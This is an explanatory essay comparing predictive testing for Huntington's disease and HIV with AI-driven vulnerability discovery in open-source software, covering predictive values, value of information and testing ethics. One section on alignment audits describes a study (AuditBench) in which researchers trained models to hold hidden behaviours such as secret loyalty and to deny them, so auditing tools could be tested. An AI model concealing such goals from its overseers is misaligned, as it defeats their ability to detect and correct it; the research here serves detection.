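# When Diagnosis Outpaces Treatment: Precedents from Medicine and Software Security, and What They Mean for AI

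## What does it mean to detect a problem before it can be fixed?

Diagnosis outpaces treatment when people can find a problem that nobody can yet fix, or when they find problems faster than anyone can fix them. Doctors and software engineers have long worked under these conditions, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models now do too.

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that progressively damages movement, thinking and mood. A blood test can show healthy adults whether they will develop it, but doctors can neither cure it nor slow it. According to the clinical primer *Huntington's disease*, under a fifth of the people at risk ask for the test. In software, the AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse, for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). By 2 November 2026, it had reported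 5,087 vulnerabilities to the programs' maintainers and knew of 629 that the maintainers had repaired.

### From a finding to a better outcome

Four steps lead from a test to any benefit: someone finds a possible problem, confirms that it is real, decides what to do about it and applies a remedy. If all goes well, a person then lives longer or better, or an attack fails.

For Huntington's disease, the early steps are easy, but there is no remedy to choose. A laboratory counts the repeats of a short piece of DNA, written CAG, in one gene. Unaffected people have about 18 to 20 repeats, and the form of the gene that causes the disease has at least 36. Confirmation was once difficult because linkage analysis, the method clinics used from 1986, was 95 to 99% accurate. Researchers isolated the gene in 1993, and *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*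 describes the direct test that followed as certain. Anyone with more than 39 repeats will develop the disease if they live to the age of onset, and anyone with a normal count will not. This makes it an unusually clear example of a predictive test, which tells a healthy person whether they will, or probably will, develop a disease.

In software, by contrast, confirming a problem is the hard step, and a remedy usually exists. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. Six outside security firms reproduce each candidate they receive, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. This process, called triage, directs limited effort to the most important findings. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, and Anthropic calls their work "the rate limiting step". Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this independent check.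 Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a similar pilot in which Microsoft and the code-hosting company GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Confirming that a bug exists is a separate job from deciding whether it is a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he writes that AI tools are very good at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context", so a report can be correct in every technical detail and still be wrong about how dangerous the bug is.

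The usual remedy for a software flaw is a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A patch protects a system only once it is installed. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, includes installing patches and verifying the installation in patch management, along with identifying, prioritizing and acquiring them.

The easiest numbers to collect come from the early steps and are the weakest evidence of benefit. Anthropic treats its count of confirmed vulnerabilities as only one proxy for impact. It considers the count of patches a more reliable but slow measure, and adds that a released patch may not be widely installed. Once maintainers have more confirmed reports than they can fix, new findings help little unless they are more serious than those already waiting and someone can recognize that they are.

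### Three gaps between detection and benefit

Sometimes no remedy exists. Medication eases some symptoms of Huntington's disease, but a person who learns at 25 that they carry the mutation has no treatment to start.

In other cases a remedy exists but using it would not help, either because the finding did not need it or because the remedy does more harm than the problem. Medicine's best-known example of an unneeded remedy is treatment after overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. A similar case in software is a genuine bug that maintainers mark "won't fix", for instance because it sits in code that an attacker cannot normally reach. Patches can also do damage. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), a fix to a program's memory handling can change the program's timing, a stricter input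 check can reject data that used to work, and upgrading one component can force a chain of upgrades to others.

Sometimes a sound remedy exists but too few people are available to apply it. Stenberg says that assessing a single report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick, so curl mainly lacks people to read and judge reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from around nine messages a month to roughly 70. Anthropic's figures suggest that other projects also lack people for the steps after assessment, since maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched far fewer, although some patches may not have arrived yet.

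The three gaps are easy to confuse because in each one a finding brings no benefit, but they call for different responses. Paying more maintainers shortens a queue of software repairs but does not help a Huntington's patient, who needs researchers to find a remedy. Where the remedy would do harm or is not needed, more staff may make matters worse by applying it more often. In those cases it may be better to leave the finding alone or to stop looking.

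### The same steps for an AI model

The corresponding fault in an AI model is misalignment, in which the model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment more broadly, as a tendency to act against the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users or society as a whole. It defines interpretability as the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings. Researchers also use the word for methods of examining those workings, rather than just the model's outputs and behavior, and this is the sense that matters for detection.

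An alignment audit is a systematic search for misalignment in a model. (In the safety report, "audit" has its older meaning, a formal review of compliance with standards.) Auditors can study the model's replies to many kinds of prompt, examine the numerical activity inside it (interpretability), or do both. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models to compare auditing tools. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and had to name the behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, they could mark every audit against a known answer.

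An audit covers finding a problem and, in part, confirming it. If it finds a behaviour that nobody can reliably train away, the developer is in roughly the position of the Huntington's clinic, which has a test result but no remedy to offer.

### How far to trust a positive result

*Is "no test is better than a bad test"?*, an article on mass testing for COVID-19, gives the standard definitions of two measures of a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To measure either one, researchers need a group of people whose true condition they already know.

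High sensitivity does not guarantee high specificity, or vice versa. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a test with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity at the chosen cut-off. It misses 2 of every 100 people with the disease and gives a positive result to 84 of every 100 people without it.

Neither number answers the question that a patient or a maintainer will ask, which is how likely a positive result is to be true. That is the positive predictive value:

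positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

It depends on how common the condition is among the people who take the test, known as its prevalence. Written with prevalence, the same quantity is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Consider a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10,000 people of whom 1% have the disease.

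| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Tests negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 positives, 90 are true, or about 15%. The test wrongly flags only one healthy person in 20, but there are 99 healthy people for every ill one, so false positives outnumber true ones. At a prevalence of 10%, the same test has a positive predictive value of 67%, and at 0.1% it has one of less than 2%. This problem is common in screening, which means testing people without symptoms, or code without reported faults, to find problems early, because most people screened do not have the condition.

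It also explains how a test can look much better in a study than in a clinic. Researchers often recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, which sets the prevalence at 50%. The test above would then show a positive predictive value of about 95%. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against reading the value directly from such a study and recommends recalculating it from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the real prevalence.

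The same measures apply to software. The outside firms judged 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed to be real. Anthropic calls the resulting 94.2% a "true positive rate", a term statisticians generally use for sensitivity. The figure is actually a positive predictive value, and a high one. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody has a list of the vulnerabilities the models missed. The 6,009 also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair, so a finding can be real and still be of little use.

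### What a result is worth

Decision theorists have a measure for this, the value of information: how much better off a decision-maker expects to be for learning a fact before choosing. For a test it is:

value of testing = expected result of the best choice made after the test − expected result of the best choice made without it − cost of testing

The "result" can be measured in money, which suits a decision-maker who is neutral about risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two alternatives for when attitudes to risk matter. In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer used expected utility, which reflects how much the person values each outcome. Later in the 1960s, Howard used the most the person should pay for the information.

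To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that treatment gives an ill person 100 units of health and takes 10 from a healthy person. Without a test, it is best to treat none of the 10,000 people above, since treating them all would gain 10,000 units and lose 99,000. With the test, treating the 585 people who test positive gains 9,000 units and loses 4,950. The test is worth 4,050 units, or about 0.4 per person, minus the cost of running it.

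Now suppose that a healthy person loses 20 units from treatment. Treating everyone who tests positive would gain 9,000 units and lose 9,900, so doctors do better to treat nobody, whatever the test shows. The test is as accurate as before, but its value, before subtracting the cost of testing, has fallen to zero. A confirming test can make it useful again. If the 585 people who tested positive take a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first's, 81 ill people and about 25 healthy ones will test positive twice. Treating only those people would gain 8,100 units and lose about 500.

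The value of a test is zero, before subtracting its cost, whenever the same choice is best after every possible result. The first term of the formula is then the outcome of that choice, averaged over the results according to how likely each is. This equals the expected outcome of making the same choice with no test, which is the second term. The two cancel, leaving only the cost, as a loss. The teaching slide *Value-of-Information* gives the same rule: there is no value of information "if you will not change your decision". It adds that free information cannot make anyone worse off, because a person can always ignore it and choose as before.

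Detecting a problem can be useful even when no remedy exists, because the result can inform decisions other than treatment. A genetic test for Huntington's disease can help people at risk decide whether to have children and how to plan their working lives. A developer who cannot correct a model can still decide not to release it.

The plain formula leaves out the comfort or pain that knowledge can bring apart from any choice, and this can break the guarantee about free information. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists the wish to end uncertainty among the motives for taking the Huntington's test, and fear of an unfavourable result among the reasons for declining it. Even the relief from uncertainty is partial. As *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* points out, people who learn that they carry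 the mutation still do not know when the disease will begin, how severe it will be or how fast it will progress.

The other omission is how people besides the decision-maker react. In the UK, insurers may ask for a predictive Huntington's result when an applicant wants more than £500,000 of cover. Relatives may learn something they had chosen not to know. If a woman tests positive and her father's family carries the disease, her father almost certainly has the mutation too. With software, the reaction can be hostile. Help Net Security describes a period when companies are still testing a patch and running the old code, while the vulnerability may be public and tools for exploiting it may be circulating.

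## Who wants a test for Huntington's disease when nothing can stop it?

In 1983 James Gusella and his colleagues found a marker for Huntington's disease, a variable stretch of DNA so close to the disease gene that parents usually pass the two on together. To use it, a clinic had to take blood from several relatives, work out which version of the marker accompanied the disease in that family, and check which version the healthy person who wanted the test had inherited. Clinics used this method, called linkage analysis, until a direct test replaced it in 1993. Forty years after clinics made the first predictions, regulators have not approved a treatment that slows the disease.

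### What the test can tell

Everyone has two copies of the gene, and one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease. An affected parent passes on either the faulty copy or the normal one, so each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease. The laboratory measures the longer of the applicant's two CAG repeats. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, give the results for 1,828 people at 50% risk whom UK centres tested between 2010 and 2014:

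| CAG repeats | What it means | People |
|---|---|---|
| 27 or fewer | The person will not develop the disease | 857 (46.9%) |
| 28 to 35 | The person will not develop it, but the repeat may lengthen in their children | 77 (4.2%) |
| 36 to 39 | The person may or may not develop it | 82 (4.5%) |
| 40 or more | The person will develop it if they live long enough | 812 (44.4%) |

About one person in 22 therefore got no clear answer about their own future. Laboratory error adds a little more doubt, since a laboratory can miss a very long repeat. A normal result is also less reassuring if nobody has tested an affected relative, because the illness in the family may have been something else.

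Normal results are slightly more common than the 50:50 odds at conception. From 1993 to 2014, 4,629 people at 50% risk had a normal result and 3,790 had an abnormal one, probably because most applicants, whose median age was 37, were still well. If a fifth of carriers show signs by a certain age, then of 100 people born at 50% risk, 40 carriers and 50 non-carriers are still healthy at that age, so a healthy person's risk has fallen to 40 in 90, or 44%.

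The test is much worse at predicting when the disease will start. Longer repeats are associated with earlier onset, and people with more than 60 repeats usually fall ill before the age of 20, according to *Huntington's disease*. At more common lengths, people with the same number of repeats fall ill at widely different ages. Statistical models can estimate the expected age of onset from repeat length, but MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues (2012), in *Recommendations for the predictive genetic test in Huntington's disease*, considered it premature to use them in counselling.

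### The testing protocol

Before clinics began predictive testing, there was serious concern that bad news would lead people to kill themselves. Geneticists had no treatment to offer that might justify the risk. The International Huntington Association, which represents patients and families, and the World Federation of Neurology's research group on Huntington's disease formed a joint committee to write guidelines. *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes how the committee first wrote them for linkage testing and then revised them after the gene was discovered. In the early years, clinics also tested people within research programmes to measure how the results affected them.

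The committee wanted minimum standards, protection for people at risk and a common reference point for ethical disputes. In 2008, a working group of family members, counsellors, psychologists, geneticists, neurologists and laboratory scientists from more than 12 European countries started another review, and MacLeod and colleagues published the outcome. They describe the document as recommendations, not rigid rules.

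A person who wants the test goes to a genetic counselling unit, where staff first make sure that the request is the person's own. Clinics should refuse requests from partners, parents, insurers, employers and governments. The counsellor then explains the disease and says plainly that no proven treatment slows it. The two also discuss the possible results (including uncertain ones), options for having children, the effects on relatives, the risk of discrimination, and the fact that a family DNA test can reveal that a man is not someone's biological father. If the person has a serious psychiatric condition, the clinic may advise delaying the test while it arranges support.

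The clinic encourages the applicant to bring a companion to each stage and plans the follow-up before taking blood. Both the applicant and the counsellor sign the consent form. The laboratory should hold back the result until very close to the appointment at which the applicant receives it, so that the counsellor cannot hint at it or steer the applicant towards or away from hearing it. Counselling continues afterwards, and the tested person decides who else may know, including their family doctor. Mandich, Lamp and colleagues (2017) report in *1993–2014* that a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist have shared the counselling in Genoa since 1989.

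An applicant can withdraw at any point, even after giving blood. At a clinic in Lyon, 9 of 94 applicants withdrew in the early years of a 24-year record that began in 1994, and 38 of 183 in the later years. The reasons applicants gave for testing hardly changed. It is unclear how many of those who withdrew had learned enough to decide they would rather not know, and how many had tired of the appointments. Either way, a one-visit blood test would have given many of them a result they turned out not to want.

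MacLeod and colleagues recommend a minimum age of 18 for testing but admit that this figure is arbitrary. They chose caution because they had no reliable evidence on whether testing helps or harms minors. They could not rely on the legal age of medical consent because it ranged from 14 in Portugal to 16 in Spain and Lithuania. An adolescent who asks for the test should still receive counselling. Adoption agencies should not have a child tested, since the child cannot choose. In practice, UK centres made exceptions, testing 68 people under 18 between 1993 and 2014, some of them to plan health or social care.

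### Relatives who do not want to know

The protocol protects people's right not to know their own genetic status. This right is simple to respect when only one person is involved, but difficult when the applicant has an affected grandparent and a healthy, untested parent. The parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and the applicant has a 25% chance.

When an applicant's parent has a 50% risk of carrying the mutation, a positive result reveals that the parent carries it, and a negative result lowers the parent's risk to a third. Of 100 such applicants, 50 have a parent with the mutation, and 25 of those inherit it. The other 75 test negative, and 25 of them have a parent who carries the mutation.

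If an applicant tests positive and the family talks, a parent who did not want to know their own status will learn it. MacLeod and colleagues ask clinics to take "extreme care" and make every effort to find a solution that satisfies both, but they do not give the parent a veto. This conflict can arise when the applicant is at 25% risk, as in 642 of the 9,407 UK tests (6.8%).

Clinics can avoid a similar conflict in pregnancy. The guidelines of the Huntington's Disease Society of America list "prenatal exclusion testing" among the options. The laboratory checks only whether the fetus inherited the relevant stretch of chromosome 4 from the affected grandparent or the unaffected one. If it came from the unaffected grandparent, the fetus is almost certainly safe, but if it came from the affected one, the fetus has the same 50% risk as its parent. Because the parent's own status remains unknown,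 a couple who end every pregnancy at 50% risk will end some in which the fetus was healthy.

### How many people took the test

Surveys in the 1980s, before clinics offered the test, generally found that most people at risk said they would take it, but far fewer did. Baig and colleagues estimate that 17.4% of UK adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

The researchers had good data on the number of tests, because all 23 UK testing centres reported to one database and only about 5% of the yearly reports were missing. After filling those gaps statistically, they counted about 8,400 tests on adults at 50% risk. The number of people at risk was much harder to estimate because there is no national register of affected families. They took an estimate of 12.3 patients per 100,000 adults and multiplied it by 4.2, the number of people at 50% risk found for each patient in the Australian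 state of Victoria. Then they added the people who became eligible during the 21 years studied. With other plausible values for the two inputs, uptake ranges from 13.7% to 26.8%.

The same method gives 15.4% in Victoria and just over 14% in Northern Ireland. Other national figures run from 5% in France to 44.7% in Slovenia, but the Slovenian figure is inflated because the researchers divided by the number of at-risk people they had already identified, which leaves out families they had missed. From 1994 to 1998, UK centres averaged 535 tests a year on people at 50% risk, and afterwards they averaged 362. A backlog of people who had been waiting for the test would produce that drop.

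The majority who expressed interest in a survey and the sixth who had taken the test by 2014 are not strictly comparable, because some of the rest will test later. The gap is still large, and it is not unique to Huntington's. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) point out in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that people express more interest in a hypothetical genetic test than in a real one. They cite uptake of around 60% for breast and ovarian cancer genes and 40% for colon cancer genes among people with a family history. Carriers of those genes can have extra screening or preventive surgery, which suggests that uptake for Huntington's is low partly because nothing can stop the disease.

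Many people at risk for Huntington's disease decline the test partly because the disease has no effective treatment. Starting in 1999, the Prospective Huntington At Risk Observational Study (PHAROS) enrolled 1,001 people in the US and Canada who had a close relative with the disease and had chosen not to be tested. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why adults at risk for Huntington's disease choose not to learn* describes an analysis of the reasons that 733 of them gave. Major reasons included the lack of an effective cure or treatment (66%) and the inability to undo the knowledge (66%). Most were not concerned about the length of the testing process (61%) or its burden (59%).

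Just over half of the 733 (53%) were also optimistic that a treatment to postpone onset would arrive within ten years. No such treatment arrived in that time, and the study closed to follow-up more than ten years ago. According to *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease*, 104 of the 1,001 changed their minds during the study and took the test elsewhere.

People who did take the test mainly wanted to reduce uncertainty. UK centres recorded reasons for 4,743 people, who could give more than one. Of these, 70.5% gave this reason, 57.7% wanted to plan their future, 38.3% to inform relatives and 23.0% to decide about having children. Only 9.6% mentioned hope of a future treatment.

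### What happened to the people who were tested

The feared wave of suicides after testing did not come. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts* reports the results of questionnaires sent to testing centres around the world. Among 4,527 people tested, the centres reported 5 suicides, 21 suicide attempts and 18 psychiatric admissions after a result, a total of 44 events (0.97%).

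All five people who killed themselves already had signs of the disease, as did 11 of those who attempted suicide and 8 of those admitted to hospital. Huntington's itself causes psychiatric symptoms, so the illness may explain some of these events better than the test does. The link to the test result is clearer among people without symptoms. Of the 13 who had such an event in the first year, 11 had received bad news, compared with about half expected by chance. A psychiatric history in the previous five years and unemployment were also associated with higher risk.

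The survey has no comparison group of untested people at risk, so it cannot show how many of the 44 events would have happened anyway. It also counts only the events that clinics knew about, and clinics lose touch with people. The 0.97% applies to volunteers who had counselling, at clinics that might postpone testing for anyone in poor mental health, so it is no guide to what would happen if people received such results by post.

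In Canada, Wiggins and colleagues gave 135 people repeated questionnaires over a year and reported the results in 1992. Linkage testing had raised the estimated risk of 37 and lowered that of 58. The other 40 had declined the test or received an uninformative result. After 12 months, both the increased-risk and decreased-risk groups had lower depression scores and greater well-being than the 40 without an answer. People were not randomly assigned to the groups, and some of the 40 had chosen not to be tested, but the finding supports applicants who say they want to end the uncertainty. In the Netherlands, Timman and colleagues gave people repeated questionnaires over seven to ten years and argued in 2004 that the shorter studies had underestimated the harm, partly because distressed participants were more likely to drop out.

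MacLeod and colleagues tell counsellors that most people adjust to their result and that some struggle with any result, including a normal one. A person who has lived for years expecting to fall ill may have made choices that they find hard to live with after a normal result.

### Is it rational to decline a free and accurate test?

The simple value-of-information formula implies that people at risk should take a free test, because many of their decisions depend on the result. Oster and colleagues used PHAROS data to study why so few people took the test, and proposed a model in which refusing it is reasonable.

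The model has three periods. First, a person decides whether to take a test that costs C. Next, they make one important choice, such as when to retire, and also enjoy or dread the future they expect. Finally, they learn the truth and live with the choice. The true probability of carrying the mutation is p. Being healthy is worth 1 to someone who planned for health. Being ill is worth 0 to someone who planned for illness and −Ω to someone who planned for health. The weight the person gives to anticipation in the middle period is δ, which is between 0 and 1.

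An untested person can believe whatever they like, as long as they act on the belief. Someone who decides to feel healthy enjoys the full anticipation, δ, and takes their chances later:

value without the test = δ + (1 − p) − pΩ

A tested person can no longer pretend. With probability 1 − p they get good news and enjoy both periods, and otherwise they get nothing:

value with the test = (1 + δ)(1 − p) − C

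Subtracting the first from the second gives:

value of testing = p(Ω − δ) − C

This holds up to a threshold value of p, above which even an optimist starts to plan for illness. For example, let p = 0.5 and Ω = 0.3. If anticipation counts for nothing (δ = 0), the model reduces to the plain formula, and the test is worth 0.15 before its cost. With δ = 0.2 it is worth only 0.05, so a small inconvenience may put the person off. With δ = 0.4 it is worth −0.05, and the person should refuse it even if it is free.

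We can compare the two accounts by looking at what people believed about their own risk. At each PHAROS visit, an investigator examined participants for signs of the disease and recorded how likely they were to have it, without telling them the result. Participants separately rated their own chance of carrying the mutation from 0 to 100. Those with only slight signs put their chance at about 40%, which is close to the truth. But as the true chance rose towards 100%, the average rating rose only to just over 50%. Among people whose signs the investigator considered unmistakable, 11% said they had no chance of carrying the mutation. The plain formula cannot explain this because it assumes that people hold accurate beliefs.

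People acted on what they believed about their risk. Those who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire during the study as those who knew they did not. The two groups also differed in divorce, pregnancy, major financial changes and recreation, though the pregnancy result rests on very few cases. Untested people behaved like those who knew they were free of the mutation, even when their signs implied a risk above 90%. The one exception was retirement, where the rate for the highest-risk group fell between those of the two tested groups. For the plain formula to produce this behaviour, planning for illness when healthy would have to be at least nine times as bad as planning for health when ill. But when Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire or have children too early or too late, the answers divided fairly evenly.

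The cost of testing does not reconcile the plain formula with how few people test either. The laboratory test cost $200 to $300, and perhaps twice that with the consultations. Only 20% of participants called the financial cost an important reason for not testing, and only 8% cited the time it took, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. In Canada, where people need not fear losing health insurance, about 7% tested, compared with 5% in the US.

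Comparing the behaviour of people who know their status with that of everyone else may exaggerate how much the result would change for a typical person who declines the test. People who know their status have mostly chosen to find out or have developed symptoms, and those with a big decision to make may be more likely to choose the test. The evidence on beliefs does not have this weakness. Someone with no plans that depend on the result has an Ω near zero, so the plain formula already makes the test worth almost nothing to them, and no theory of optimism is needed to explain why they decline it.

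The disease may also explain part of the optimism, since it can damage people's awareness of their own symptoms. Oster and colleagues reply that the ratings barely changed even among people whose signs were mild. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, which discusses their model, calls their evidence for the role of emotions and personal beliefs "compelling". The particular mechanism is less certain, because Oster and colleagues concede that a rival model of wishful thinking fits their data almost as well.

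If this account is broadly right, making the test cheaper or easier to get would do little to raise uptake. Showing people what they could do differently with the answer would do more, because they would then lose more by planning wrongly. A less accurate test might even attract more people, since it would leave room for hope. Accidentally revealing a result could harm someone who had good reasons for avoiding it, which supports the protocol's strict rules on confidentiality.

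### What people did with the result

Of the test's uses, family planning depends most directly on the result. A carrier can have prenatal testing, have a clinic create embryos and implant one without the mutation, or decide against children. The test's value for career and financial decisions is harder to trace, because the recorded reasons for testing are as broad as "future planning". The PHAROS comparison does suggest that people who learn they carry the mutation make changes in their lives.

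Some people take the test as proof that they are ill. Oster and colleagues found that 30% of PHAROS participants who acknowledged symptoms had taken the test, and in another study, COHORT, 75% of people who noticed symptoms before testing went on to be tested. By that stage the result tells people little they do not already know, but it can support a disability claim. They also no longer have any optimism to protect. The model predicts that people will refuse the test while healthy and accept it when ill, provided that the proof has value of its own.

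Carriers can also take part in research. MacLeod and colleagues want counsellors to raise the option before the test, and a trial of a drug meant to delay onset needs healthy people who carry the mutation.

### From the gene to a candidate treatment

Discovering the gene gave drug developers a target. The gene contains the instructions for a protein called huntingtin, and the extra CAG repeats give the protein an abnormally long chain of glutamine, one of its building blocks. The altered protein damages nerve cells. A drug that made cells produce less of it might slow the disease, but this approach has already failed in one large trial. Roche stopped giving patients its drug tominersen in 2021 after a review found no benefit over placebo.

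Surgeons inject AMT-130, a gene therapy from uniQure, into the brain once. It uses a harmless virus to deliver instructions for a short piece of RNA that blocks the production of huntingtin. In September 2025 uniQure reported that 12 patients given the high dose had declined 75% less over 36 months, on a combined scale of movement, thinking and daily function, than similar untreated patients from a separate observational study.

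The result is striking, but the study design was weak. The patients knew they had undergone brain surgery, and that knowledge can affect scores on tests and questionnaires. Matching on recorded characteristics does not ensure that the two groups would have declined at the same rate without treatment. With 12 patients, one or two unusual cases can shift the average. The four-year data, released in September 2026, were weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the application for review on 2 November 2026 and is due to decide by 1 May 2027. Acceptance means that the FDA considers the application complete enough to assess, not that it has found the therapy effective.

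The trial enrolled people who already had symptoms, so approval would not in itself give healthy carriers a treatment to start, though it might give them a reason to watch for early signs. Baig and colleagues expected demand for testing to rise once a therapy could help people before symptoms appear. The UK clinic records end in 2014 and the Lyon records in 2017, too early to show any response to AMT-130.

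A therapy for healthy carriers would quickly expose a shortage of counselling. The UK estimate implies that about 48,000 adults were at 50% risk at some time between 1994 and 2014, and more than 80% of them had not taken the test. Some of the untested have since died or fallen ill, but if only 10,000 of the rest came forward, UK centres working at their average pace since 1999 would need more than 27 years to test them.

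## What were HIV and Alzheimer's tests worth before treatments came?

Huntington's disease still has no treatment that slows it, so its test is useful only for what people can do with the knowledge. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, and Alzheimer's disease allow a fuller assessment because in both cases the test came before the drugs. The FDA licensed an HIV antibody test in March 1985, two years before the first drug against the virus and eleven years before the drug combinations that kept most patients alive. In 1993 geneticists linked a common gene variant to a higher risk of Alzheimer's, and in 2012 the FDA approved a brain scan for one of the proteins that mark the disease. Lecanemab, the first drug to clearly slow Alzheimer's in a large trial, reached patients in 2023.

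### Protecting the blood supply

The HIV antibody test was useful immediately, mostly to patients who received donated blood. It detects proteins that the immune system makes in response to HIV. As the Los Angeles Times (1985) explained three weeks before the test was licensed, a positive result showed exposure to the virus but not whether the person had AIDS or would develop it. Evidence of exposure was enough for a blood bank to discard the donation, which protected the patient who would have received it.

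Abbott's *How One Test Changed HIV*, an account by the company that made the test, reports that an estimated 1 in 90 transfusions in some US cities were infected. Since March 1983, officials had been asking members of high-risk groups not to give blood. In January 1985, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, published its *Provisional Public Health Service Inter-Agency Recommendations for Screening Donated Blood and Plasma*, in time for the new test.

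From March, blood centres asked people with a known risk factor not to donate and tested the blood of everyone they accepted. CDC's *Revised Public Health Service Definition of Persons Who Should Refrain from Donating* cites the small number of donors who tested positive as evidence that the request was working. Centres needed both steps because a newly infected donor could pass the test in the weeks before antibodies appeared. Transmission through transfusion fell substantially, according to *US Public Health Service Guidelines for Testing and Counseling Blood and Plasma*, and by 1996 health officials wanted centres to add a test for part of the virus itself.

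Screening also gave people a reason to donate blood just to learn their HIV status, and some of them would have been infected too recently to test positive. The federal government therefore paid for separate sites where anyone could take the test without donating.

### Should a healthy person take the HIV test?

The case for testing individuals was much weaker. In a review reprinted by the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2021), Paul, Hays and Coates write that medicine could at first offer little to people who tested positive, while a positive result brought distress and could lead to the loss of a job, insurance, friends or civil liberties.

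Testing harmed some people. Heilman (1986) describes a cafeteria worker whose employer fired him after learning that he had tested positive, although he did not have AIDS. Pomerleau reports that in the same year the Justice Department announced that federal law allowed employers to discriminate over HIV and AIDS. Insurers wanted to test applicants for HIV as they did for other deadly diseases, and Institutional Investor's *Bungling the AIDS Crisis* describes the resulting hostility between the industry and gay organisations. Counselling notes from Columbia University's Gay Health Advocacy Project (GHAP, 1986) describe a man whose doctor ordered the test without his knowledge and told him the result in a parking lot.

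Gay newspapers argued over the HIV test for years. *Silence Equals Death*, Heller's dissertation on two of them, treats the test as one of the three main disputes of 1981 to 1986. Gay Men's Health Crisis, a support organisation in New York, was among the groups advising men against taking it. The organisation advised everyone to use condoms, whatever their test result. If a man followed that advice either way, the test has no value to him under the value-of-information formula, and he still faces its drawbacks.

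Health officials argued that people who knew they had HIV would take more care to protect their partners. CDC (1985) recommended counselling, and in some cases testing, for women at increased risk who were or might become pregnant, because a mother can pass the virus to her baby. No drug could yet prevent that, but a woman who tested positive could postpone pregnancy or avoid breastfeeding.

Later evidence partly supported the officials. In 1999 Weinhardt and colleagues pooled 27 studies of HIV counselling and testing. People who tested positive, and couples in which one partner had the virus, reduced unprotected sex more than untested people did, but people who tested negative did not. Most of the studies relied on self-reports, and people who choose to be tested may already be more inclined to change. People who tested positive bore the risk of discrimination, while the benefit went mainly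 to their partners.

Anonymous testing was one way to narrow this gap, since it reduced the personal risk of being tested without changing what people learned. In Oregon, health officials wanted "confidential" testing, with names on file, to track the epidemic. Activists replied that people at high risk would stay away unless clinics used numbers instead of names. After a year of debate, all but three of the state's county health departments were offering anonymous tests (McRae, 1987, *Health departments offer anonymous HIV tests*).

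Other institutions were meanwhile testing people who were unlikely to have the virus. *Screening for HIV* lists the armed forces, Foreign Service officers and their dependents, and Peace Corps applicants, and warns that any rise in the false-positive rate could turn a screening programme into "a social catastrophe". A recruit could lose his career over a false positive, whereas a blood bank would lose only one donation. The false-positive rate matters so much because few of the people tested have the virus. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has it and the test misses nobody. If the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 100,000, about ten of every 11 positive results are true. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about one in 11 is.

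### How the advice changed as drugs arrived

In 1986 an independent board halted a trial of the antiviral drug AZT because 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 taking the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987. All the patients in the trial already had AIDS or serious symptoms, so the result gave healthy people with a positive test little reason to start treatment.

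The case for HIV testing grew stronger in 1989. A US trial found that AZT delayed illness in people without symptoms whose CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, had fallen below 500. The CDC also advised doctors to give preventive drugs against pneumocystis pneumonia, a common cause of death in AIDS, once the count fell below 200. People who knew they were infected could now have regular counts and start treatment in time. Gay Men's Health Crisis reversed its position that year and urged people at risk to take the test.

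Part of this new advice had weak support. The Concorde trial, run in Britain, Ireland and France, randomly assigned 1,749 people without symptoms to take AZT at once or to wait until they fell ill. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive, a difference that chance could explain. The early benefit of AZT had faded, partly because the virus became resistant to it. Preventing pneumonia remained a good reason to test. Pregnancy was another, since a trial published in 1994 found that AZT cut the share of infected babies from about 25% to 8%.

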